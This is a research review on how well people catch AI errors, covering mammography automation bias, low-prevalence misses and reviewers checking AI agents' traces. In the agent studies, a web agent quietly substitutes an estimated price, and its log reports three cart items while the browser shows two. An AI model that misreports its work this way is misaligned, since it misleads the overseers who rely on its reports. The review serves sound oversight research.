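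Twelve pathologists, with an average of almost ten years' experience after their training, used SMILY on three prostate images and an ordinary ranked list of results on three others. They all preferred SMILY. On seven-point scales, they rated its capability at 6.0, versus 4.7 for the list, and its benevolence at 5.8, versus 2.6. They also found it took less effort. But neither their diagnostic accuracy (p = .55) nor their confidence in the diagnosis (p = .70) differed significantly between the two.

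Trust in the tool therefore rose without a measurable gain in accuracy, much as the pessimists would predict. Some of that trust was probably justified, because the tool did what pathologists asked of it. In a separate test, pathologists who didn't know which results came from the sliders rated the requested feature as much more prominent in those results (5.4 out of 7) than in the others (2.6). The main study could also have missed a real change in accuracy, because it had only 12 participants and six deliberately contentious images.

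When the search returned something unexpected, the pathologists wondered whether they or the algorithm had made a mistake. Some used the controls to crop out a gland that they suspected of misleading the search, then ran it again. The optimists hope for this kind of checking, but it depended on knowing which features should matter. The people who adjusted defendants' details in Liu and colleagues' experiment lacked that knowledge.

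But an expert can also use the controls to look for results that agree with them. Some pathologists felt reassured when each refinement brought up more results that matched the diagnosis they had in mind. One worried about putting too much of their own interpretation into the sliders and "hoping to get that response back". The researchers found no sign that this had made decisions worse, but they suggest that the software could point out refinements the pathologist hasn't tried.

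For *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues built an interactive display for AI Clinician, a model that recommends how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model sorts patients into 750 possible states and recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Twenty-four intensive-care clinicians used the display on real patient cases while thinking aloud.

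Explanations made the clinicians more confident in their decisions and led them to rate the AI as more useful, but didn't seem to change how often they followed it. Some clinicians ignored every recommendation, and others relied on at least part of each one. Many "negotiated", following one part of a recommendation while adjusting or delaying another. A clinician might give the recommended fluid but hold back the vasopressor.

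This study can't provide a catch rate because nobody knew which recommendations were wrong. Doctors disagree about how to treat sepsis, and a patient can die even after the best possible decision. The extra confidence might therefore have been false or well founded. Partial acceptance would also complicate any simple count of catches, since a clinician could reject the harmless half of a bad recommendation and follow the dangerous half.

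Much of the remaining research on explanations of medical AI measures only trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* reviewed seven studies of medical imaging, four of which found that explanations were associated with greater trust. In one survey, 70% of pathology specialists agreed that highlighted regions had increased their trust. Measuring trust alone doesn't show whether explanations help clinicians catch AI errors or give them false confidence.

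### Missed cancers and a successful trial

Most of the errors discussed so far were things the AI said or marked, but in cancer screening the more dangerous error is often a cancer the AI fails to mark. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied ten readers from the British breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that outlined and scored suspicious regions. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy mammograms that it falsely marked.

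Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% (about ten) without AI but only 39% (five or six) with it. Experience did not protect these readers from the AI's omissions, although it had protected the best readers in the aneurysm study from false marks. One possible reason is that an expert can examine a false mark and dismiss it, but has nothing specific to check when the AI leaves a cancer unmarked.

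Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy mammograms with false marks when they used AI, compared with 21% without it. This is surprising, because false marks would be expected to cause false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy case with three marks, scored at 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on this case without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured readers in the same way as having no marks.

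With AI, the readers called back fewer women with cancer and fewer without it, as they would if they had raised their threshold for recall. However, they read different mammograms with and without AI, and every reader worked without AI first, so the order may explain part of the change.

Eye-tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze on a point slightly less often when the AI had missed a cancer (0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without AI). Pesapane attributes the readers' misses to this change, writing that the visual search contracted. But a 6% fall seems small compared with the number of cancers the readers missed. Some may have looked straight at a tumour and decided it was nothing because the AI had not flagged it.

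*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found a similar shift of attention with a better outcome. With AI support, radiologists spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. The researchers call this a more efficient search, but it carries the same risk as the tunnel display if the cancer is outside the areas that attract attention.

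The largest test of AI in screening, a randomised Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, had a good result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI-supported reading detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual reading by two radiologists. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, puts specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, at 98.5%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not significant.

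This doesn't contradict the reader studies. Overall detection depends on how often readers find the cancers that the AI marks and those that it doesn't:

overall detection = m × a + (1 − m) × b

where m is the share of cancers that the AI marks, a is the share of marked cancers that readers find, and b is the share of unmarked cancers that they find.

Suppose that the AI marks 80 of every 100 cancers. Without seeing the marks, readers would find 64 of those 80 and ten of the other 20, or 74 in all. With the marks, they find 76 of the 80 but only four of the other 20, which makes 80 in all. Screening has improved, and nobody running the programme would want to switch the AI off. Yet readers now miss six cancers they would have found without it. (These numbers are invented to resemble the trial's overall result, and the trial did not report such a split.)

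The AI in Taib and colleagues' study was wrong on 28 of 60 cases, because the researchers needed enough errors to measure. A more accurate AI gives readers fewer chances to be misled. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI assistance more than doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). Accuracy fell after AI help in 32 readings, and the researchers attributed 12 of those strictly to people adopting the AI's error. Those 12 are 0.2% of the assisted readings, but equal to a tenth of the number of wrong predictions.

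*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, also found that AI improved performance overall, with an automation bias rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make the bias significantly more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors more severe.

The Swedish trial can't show whether the display itself helped, because it tested several uses of AI together. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram and also gave them decision support. Mammograms scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. To isolate the display's effect, the trial would have needed another group with the same scores and the same number of readers but no marks on the images.

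The scores could also have affected the cancers that the AI overlooked. *Performance across different versions* reports that, in retrospective data, software version 1.7, which was used in Sweden, gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of those that appeared between screenings. Under the Swedish rule, the other 55% of the cancers that appeared between screenings would have had one reader instead of two. Some of those cancers were probably not yet visible, so a second reader could not have found them all.

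Screening programmes can also use AI without showing its marks to the first readers. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, which *AI software as a third reader* also describes, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement was found to be superior to ordinary double reading. It prevents the areas the AI leaves unmarked from influencing the first two readings, although its marks could still sway the discussion.

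## Whether people still check when errors are rare

Most screening mammograms show no cancer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America, so a radiologist may read hundreds of healthy mammograms in a row. People who review the output of a good AI system are in much the same position. In the lung pathology trial, for example, the AI was wrong in only 2.3% of the assisted readings.

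Experiments on displays usually include far more errors than people would meet at work, because researchers need errors to measure how often people catch them. Half of the AI's answers were wrong in Kim and colleagues' study of sources and explanations, as were nine of the ten solutions in Zhou and colleagues' maths experiment. Someone who finds a mistake every few minutes has good reason to keep looking, but might check much less after 200 correct outputs. A display that raises the catch rate in the laboratory might therefore make little difference at work.

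### What a sensible reviewer would do

Checking less can be a reasonable response to a better AI. A check that is worth 10 cents when the AI is wrong one time in five is worth one cent when it is wrong one time in 50.

Signal detection theory leads to a similar conclusion about reviewers who do look at every output. The criterion that keeps the total cost of their mistakes lowest is

c = (1 / d′) × ln[ ((1 − e) / e) × (F / M) ]

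where e is the error rate, F is the cost of a false alarm, M is the cost of a missed error and ln is the natural logarithm. Take a reviewer with a d′ of 1.53, and suppose that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If half of the outputs are wrong, the best criterion is 0, and the reviewer catches 78% of the errors. If only 2% are wrong, the best criterion is 2.54, and the reviewer catches about 4% of them. The reviewer is just as good at telling right from wrong in both cases, but when errors are so rare, most outputs that look slightly odd are correct.

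A low catch rate therefore doesn't prove carelessness. In many jobs, though, a missed error is much worse than a false alarm. If it is 49 times as bad, the best criterion at a 2% error rate is 0 again, and the reviewer should catch 78% of errors. But the reviewer has to do the extra checks and deal with the false alarms, while a miss may harm a patient or customer instead.

### Complacency

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested whether people stop watching automation that behaves consistently. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed high or stayed low for some people, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

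After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation whose reliability changed. This suggests that people watch less closely once automation has become predictable, but it doesn't establish that they miss more failures simply because failures are rarer.

When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, no matter how reliable the routine was. Someone who only reviews may therefore stay more alert than a doctor or programmer who reviews between other tasks. Most of the display experiments gave people nothing else to do, so their catch rates could be higher than those in a busy workplace.

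The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't overcome this. An informative display doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In Gegoff and colleagues' vehicle experiment, even students who could see how the software worked caught a smaller share of its wrong advice when it was more reliable.

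### Rare targets

Research on visual search provides more direct evidence about the effect of rarity. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for targets in simulated baggage. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have since found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

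One of the studies of radiologists used the same images when cancer was rare and when it was common. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes how researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months. The radiologists there missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a session where half of the cases had cancer. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a researcher's own account of this work, suggests that about half of the cancers missed in screening may be missed because they are rare. That is a rough estimate, and the radiologists may also have tried harder in a session they knew was a test.

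How often each kind of target appears matters too. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, a reviewer who reliably catches an AI's usual mistakes could easily miss a kind of mistake they have hardly ever seen.

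Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. Early researchers attributed the misses to a shift in criterion, meaning that people become more willing to answer that nothing is there. Eye-tracking studies later found that people often never look directly at a rare target, and are more likely to dismiss it when they do.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested whether people miss rare targets because their attention drifts. Sixty people searched for a coloured T among Ls, which was present on either 10% or 50% of trials. After a quarter of the trials, the researchers asked whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed a larger share of the targets when they were rare, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. The finding relies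 on people's own reports of their thoughts, and searching for a T is much duller than reviewing an AI's work. If mind wandering also explains missed AI errors, a display that makes checking easier won't help much when the reviewer is thinking about something else.

### How many outputs an experiment needs

Researchers could simply test displays at realistic error rates, but the experiments would have to be very large. Suppose that reviewers catch 60% of errors with one display and 75% with another. The number of wrong outputs that each group must judge is roughly

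n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). The result is 7.84 × 0.4275 / 0.0225, or about 149 wrong outputs per group. If 2% of outputs are wrong, each group has to judge about 7,450 outputs to meet that many errors.

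This assumes that every judgement is independent, which it usually isn't. A lenient reviewer will miss many errors, so ten judgements from one person are less informative than one judgement each from ten people. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of wrong outputs each reviewer judges and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same person. With ten wrong outputs per reviewer and a modest correlation of 0.1, the sample has to be 1.9 times as large.

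| Error rate | Outputs per group if judgements are independent | Outputs per group with ten errors per reviewer (ρ = 0.1) | Outputs per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 298 | about 570 | 20 |
| 20% | 745 | about 1,420 | 50 |
| 10% | 1,490 | about 2,830 | 100 |
| 2% | 7,450 | about 14,150 | 500 |

Each reviewer in the last row would need more than eight hours at about a minute per output, the pace of Zhou and colleagues' students. Even in the lung pathology trial, a large clinical trial, the AI made only 120 errors, fewer than a single group would need here. Detecting a smaller difference between displays, such as 60% versus 65%, would take many more, about 1,470 wrong outputs per group.

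Planting extra errors makes the experiment smaller, but it also changes the conditions the researchers want to study. Researchers could instead recruit 149 people per group and show each person 49 correct outputs and one error. This takes just as many outputs but removes the correlation within reviewers, and it tests what people do when the first error comes as a surprise. Pilots in the NASA synthesis were much more likely to miss an outside event when nothing had gone wrong before it. The error would have to vary from person to person, or the result might depend on one unusually easy or difficult example.

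### How long people look

People may hardly look at an explanation even when errors are fairly common. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 online participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. Most participants also saw an explanation, presented as highlighted data, a bar chart or text. The AI was wrong on four of the 15 students.

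In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option. Of those tested, 87% didn't follow it, although they had all passed an ordinary attention test. But this was the easiest case in the set, and everyone had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to read on.

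Throughout the study, participants spent about half as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. This saves time, but errors that the person and the AI share get the least scrutiny. A reviewer who misreads a scan the same way the AI does probably won't open the display that could reveal the mistake.

People who answered quickly weren't necessarily careless. Final answers given in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% of those that took over 20 seconds, perhaps because people spent longer on difficult cases. More reading time didn't mean better judgement either. People spent about four times as long on their final answer with text explanations as with none. Among those who saw text and had no previous experience with AI, 76.7% switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong, but 73.3% also switched when it was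 wrong and they were right. People with experience of AI distinguished better between the two cases, switching 51.1% and 36.9% of the time respectively. These subgroup figures are only descriptive, but they are a reason not to treat time spent as evidence of checking.

### Early errors and long sessions

If people check less after a run of correct outputs, the order in which errors appear should matter. Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 713 people in total (*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*). Participants saw blurred photographs in which a supposed AI had drawn a box around a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it.

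In the first experiment, the AI was right on 60% of 40 images. Some people saw most of its errors early and others saw most of them late, but the order made little difference. The effect was clearest on difficult images where the AI's box was wrong. On these, people's final boxes overlapped with the AI's by 19% on average if they had seen most errors early, and by 24% if they had seen most of them late. Early errors seem to have made people slightly more wary, though both groups rated the AI's accuracy and trustworthiness almost the same.

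In the second experiment, the AI's accuracy differed between groups in the first session. Everyone was then told it had been updated, and in the next session the groups agreed with it about equally often. People may have treated the updated AI as a new system.

Pesenti and colleagues contrast this with a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues, in which the order mattered more. People who saw the AI succeed early relied on it too much, while those who saw it fail early underestimated it. Nourani and colleagues' participants chose which cases to inspect and couldn't correct the AI, whereas Pesenti and colleagues' participants had to respond to every box, which may have kept them attentive. Even in the half of Pesenti and colleagues' session when the AI was more accurate, one box in five was wrong, so the experiment is weak evidence about a reviewer who hasn't seen an error all week.

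A period of frequent errors may not make people more careful for long either. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people classify 216 images with help from a supposed AI. Its accuracy started at about 90%, fell steadily to about 45%, and then recovered. People's performance afterward returned to its earlier level, with a d′ of about 2.0 for classifying the images, although the researchers had expected them to reject wrong advice more effectively.

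Long experiments may also create some of the overreliance they measure. Zhang, Tong and colleagues point out in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* that many well-known studies gave people 20 to 50 decisions in a row, which could tire them and make them complacent. They asked 47 participants to work out the professions of the people in 50 short biographies, with an AI that was wrong exactly once in every five.

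People accepted more of the AI's wrong answers as they went on. The acceptance rate rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block of five biographies, or roughly 13 points from the first block to the last. Among people who did all the biographies in one sitting, the estimated time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. Practice could explain some of the increase in speed, but practice alone shouldn't have led people to accept more errors.

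Zhang and colleagues tested whether the length of the session was to blame by having other participants do five biographies at a time, with at least an hour between sessions. This didn't reduce overreliance overall, and only the group without explanations showed a slight drop during the series. The groups were small, and participants found the ten separate sessions annoying, so it remains unclear whether people had become tired or had come to trust the AI.

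A long series of decisions can make an experiment unrealistic, depending on the job. Someone who asks a chatbot an occasional question never faces 50 decisions in a row, but a radiologist or content moderator may face hundreds in a day. Short experiments could underestimate complacency in these jobs.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Asking people for their own answer first is one way to make them think about every case. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and two other designs that force people to engage with a decision. Spillner and colleagues report that these designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but that participants liked them less.

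Answering a question before seeing the AI's suggestion only partly protects people from its errors. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes, first alone, then with an AI's suggestion, and finally with one of six kinds of extra help. In 203 cases, a person's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, and people abandoned their correct answer in 94 of them (46%). When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer 42% of the time. Even after committing to an answer, they showed little ability to tell good advice from bad.

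Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion may also lead people to reject good advice. In Spillner and colleagues' study, people whose first answer was wrong kept it about half the time when the AI was right. The longer they had spent on that answer, the less likely they were to change it. The study did not compare them with people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately, so answering first may not be why they kept their wrong answers.

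The reviewing time per error grows as the AI improves. At a 2% error rate, a reviewer has to make 50 first judgements for every error the AI makes. If each takes a minute, that's 50 minutes of work per error, whether or not the reviewer catches it. A hospital might accept this for cancer screening, but a company that uses AI to draft routine emails would lose most of the time it had hoped to save.

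### Confidence scores and highlighted text

An approach that takes fewer resources is to tell reviewers which outputs need attention. One of the six kinds of help in Chen and colleagues' experiment was a confidence score for the AI, shown beside an estimate of the person's own performance. Accuracy rose significantly among the 18 people who saw these scores (p = .004). But the result combines questions that the AI got right with those it got wrong, so the scores may have mainly helped people accept correct answers.

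The experiment is weaker evidence about the other kinds of help, because the paper labels them inconsistently. For example, the text attributes a significant fall in trust to questions that the AI asked the user, while the results table attributes it to charts of past performance. According to the text, neither the AI's questions nor asking people to enter their own confidence significantly improved accuracy. People rated the AI's questions lower for ease and usefulness than a plain text explanation (3.9 compared with 5.4). It seems that people liked the help somewhat less when it made them reflect, and there was no clear benefit, though each group had only 18 members.

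For longer outputs, software can highlight the words or sentences the AI is least certain about. In their review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) report that such highlights have changed people's behaviour in experiments. But they doubt that many organisations will want to draw attention to the weak parts of their own chatbot's answers.

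Highlighting also produces more false warnings as errors become rarer. Suppose software flags 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. If half of all outputs are wrong, 89% of the flagged ones are wrong. If only 2% are wrong, 1,000 outputs include 20 errors, and the software flags 16 of them along with 98 correct outputs. Only 14% of the flagged outputs are then wrong, and users may learn to ignore the flags.

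Even so, 14% is seven times the original error rate. A reviewer who reads only the flagged outputs has 114 to check instead of 1,000, and about one in seven contains an error, which should make it easier to stay alert. But the other 886 outputs still contain four errors. A reviewer would have to read more than 200 of them to find one, and the lack of a flag makes each look safe, much as it did with the cancers that the mammography AI left unmarked.

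### Telling people to be sceptical

Warnings are the easiest remedy to add, and many chatbots already display one. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one experiment with medical students, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not significantly change how they used its diagnostic advice. In another study, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular false claims.

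Peters and Scharlau tested a more forceful instruction. Before the task, they told some participants to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. They also told them that the AI's errors could be obvious to people and that their intuition was a useful guide. They told the other participants that the AI was very good but might make some errors.

| Instruction | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
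|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 54.0% | 14.1% |
| Be sceptical | 55.8% | 14.9% |

The sceptical instruction made almost no difference to either rate. In a separate analysis of how well people classified the images, those told to be sceptical gained slightly less from correct advice, while wrong advice harmed both groups about equally. According to the paper's abstract, the instruction worsened performance, but according to its discussion, performance didn't change overall and only tended slightly in that direction, which fits the data better. Results also varied between the study's four experiments, and in one of them people did better with the instruction.

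The timing of a warning might matter. Peters and Scharlau mention a 2024 study by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer did reduce overreliance, and suggest that this was because it stayed on the screen throughout. More specific warnings also look promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe research by Cabrera and colleagues in which telling people where an AI tended to fail helped them find its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. But someone must first find out where the AI fails, and update the description when the model changes.

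### Planting known errors

Organisations can also raise the error rate on purpose by mixing known errors into the reviewer's work and revealing them afterwards. Airport security and radiology researchers have studied this idea for years. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods Wolfe and colleagues tried for helping people find rare targets. Making people respond more slowly or search in pairs didn't help. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, helped people find more rare targets, and this also increased false alarms.

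*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports a gentler version, in which researchers spread the known targets through the session instead of grouping them. People missed fewer rare targets. The benefit depended on how often the known targets matched the rare ones, so practice at finding one kind of target helped less with finding another. Planted AI errors would probably have to resemble real ones, which is difficult when nobody knows what the next serious error will look like.

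Checking planted errors also takes time that might be better used to have a second person review each case. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

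## Whether visual summaries help people review the work of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as opening web pages, editing files and running commands, so its work takes much longer to check than a single answer. A reviewer who needs a minute to check a maths solution might need half an hour for a long web search, and someone who rarely finds a mistake is unlikely to spend that long. Designers hope a visual summary can shorten the review without hiding errors.

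Researchers call the record of an agent's work a trace. It usually starts with a plan, followed by a description of each action, often with the agent's reason for it and a screenshot of the page. Some traces also summarise groups of actions. The final answer comes at the end.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. Three participants noticed this, but none of them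 arrived at the right figure. In another task, a participant used the agent to order a pizza and two side dishes. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, although the browser showed only two.

Nine of the 12 found the traces wordy or repetitive. Shortening them is risky, though, because an error may occupy a single line. "Looked up ticket prices" would be a fair summary of what the agent did at the aquarium's website, but it would hide that one of the prices was a guess. A trace detailed enough to show the guess may be so long that people skip that line.

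### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A short written account had underlined phrases that worked like citations. A checklist gave the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had completed. It also listed the assumptions behind the answer, such as that a museum member would bring no guests. In all three, people could click on an item to see the relevant screenshots, and the full trace remained available.

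Each person used each kind of summary to judge three finished results, two wrong and one right. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Summary | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average time per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 391 s |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 s |
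| Checklist | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 s |

People using the checklist were the most accurate on both wrong and right results, so they weren't simply rejecting more results. But each summary was tested on different tasks, and the errors in the checklist's tasks may have been easier to catch. Participants could also answer that they had too little information to decide, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks.

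The checklist doesn't fit the optimists' account very well, because people took about a third longer with it. They also went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Some complained that the checklist was disconnected from the story of what the agent had done, but that may have helped if it sent them back to the trace.

People who accepted wrong results often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Others said there was supporting evidence, though they hadn't looked at all of it.

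### More confidence without more catches

For the third study, the researchers built a display around the checklist and compared it with the original trace. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the matching line of the trace and highlighted part of the screenshot. A green tick marked requirements the agent had met, a yellow question mark marked those whose status was unknown, and a red cross marked those the evidence contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four results with the new display and four with the original trace. Half of the results were wrong. The researchers balanced the tasks between the two displays, which they had not done in the second study.

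Overall accuracy was 73% with the original trace and 77% with the new display, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. The paper doesn't give separate catch rates, but its averages for time and confidence imply the counts below.

| Measure | Original trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Time taken to reject a wrong result | 271 s | 230 s |
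| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right result (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People caught the same number of errors with the new display as without it. Accuracy rose slightly because they raised two fewer false alarms. They seemed to find errors faster with the display, but the confidence interval for that difference includes zero.

People who accepted wrong results became more confident in them (g = 0.85 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 1.88). The effect could be anywhere from almost zero to very large, and the comparison is based on 11 missed errors with each display. If the effect is real, it is a clear case of false confidence.

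With the original trace, people were also noticeably less sure of the wrong results they accepted than of the right ones. A reviewer could have used that doubt to decide which results to check again. With the new display, people were about equally sure of the right and wrong results they accepted.

The green ticks may be part of the reason. They looked like the results of a check, but the researchers had prepared them by hand from the agent's own account without verifying it. If the agent wrongly reported in the trace that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick, and anyone who compared the tick with the trace would find that they agreed. One participant said that a tick made the system seem completely certain.

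The study therefore tests only a display that repeats the agent's claims, not one in which a separate program checks each requirement against the website. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced any difference in results between the two displays. They tended to check what was easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

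### Why step diagrams suit arithmetic better

A diagram of steps gave the best results in Zhou and colleagues' maths experiment, but the flowchart gave the worst results here. The most likely explanation is that the steps in a maths solution contain everything needed to check them. If a box shows 10 × 20 = 150, a student can see the mistake without leaving the screen.

A box in a web agent's flowchart might read "find reviews of each hike". The step is sensible, but the box looks the same whether the agent read the right reviews, stopped after the first page or misunderstood them, so the reviewer has to open the screenshots or visit the website to find out. The flowchart made the plan easy to check, but most of the problems were in how the agent had carried it out, and seeing a sensible plan gave people a reason to stop checking.

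The flowchart did help when the plan itself was wrong. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had no step for checking whether a reviewer had a child, although the task required that check.

In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 regular users of AI agents to review finished office tasks, such as screening CVs or sorting news articles. In half of the sessions, participants had the request, a record of the agent's progress and the final output. In the other half, they could also open a graph of the completed work, inspect each step's inputs and outputs, and rerun steps. They reached the right verdict in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it, a statistically significant difference.

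| What had gone wrong | Caught without the graph | Caught with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The request sent two groups of articles to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The request left out a separate sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent treated a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The agent read a list of old reviews but didn't use it to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

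The graph helped most when the error appeared as a wrong or missing branch. One participant saw the agent writing to two sheets and said, "There should be a third branch." The graph helped little with the fictional place, because a step that checks a candidate's location looks normal even when the agent gets the location wrong. In the last case, the graph was missing a connection between two steps, but most people didn't notice.

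The first two errors were in the request, not the agent's work. The graph helped less with the agent's own errors, which people caught in 5 of 12 sessions with it and 2 of 11 without it. Every case contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have had a perfect score, and the study can't show whether the graph would have caused more false alarms on good work.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with the flowchart's poor results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used different tasks and compared the flowchart with two other summaries, not with the plain trace. A flowchart could therefore be better than a long trace but worse than a checklist.

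How participants used the material seems to have mattered as much as the graph. Wu and colleagues checked recordings of the sessions to see whether participants compared one source with another, for example the request with the output. Those who did reached the right verdict in 17 of 23 sessions. Those who looked only at the final output succeeded in one of ten, and the two who looked only at the graph both failed. One participant who relied on the output found three CVs in the folder and three entries in the spreadsheet, and assumed that the screening had worked. More careful people probably compare more, so comparing may not explain the whole difference in success.

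### Errors that announce themselves

Programmers can also understand a coding agent's trace faster when they see it as a diagram. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, a tool that draws an agent's actions as a branching tree and marks failed steps in red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about traces from real coding sessions, half with the tree and half with an ordinary text log. They got 95% right with the tree and 76% with the log, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100.

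That is a large improvement in speed and accuracy, but participants were answering questions about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Someone asked to locate an error already knows there is one, while a reviewer in daily work first has to suspect that something is wrong. Nobody in this experiment had to accept or reject a result.

The tool also marks a step red only when the software detects a failure. In one example, a programmer followed three red steps and found that the agent couldn't save its work because it lacked permission to write files. If the agent had saved the wrong figures instead, every step would have run without an error and none would have turned red.

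Silent errors of this kind are much harder for people to notice. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it had a defect that made hidden checks visibly fail, and sometimes it had a silent defect that passed those checks. Participants readily noticed the defects that caused visible failures, but they often missed the silent ones while remaining highly confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

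The experiment didn't compare displays, so it can't show whether a diagram would have helped. It does suggest that a display's success may depend heavily on which errors the researchers choose. A tool that highlights failed steps will do well when most of the errors in the test are failed steps. But a reviewer using it might still miss most of the errors that matter in practice, since a competent agent will usually notice and fix obvious failures before it finishes.

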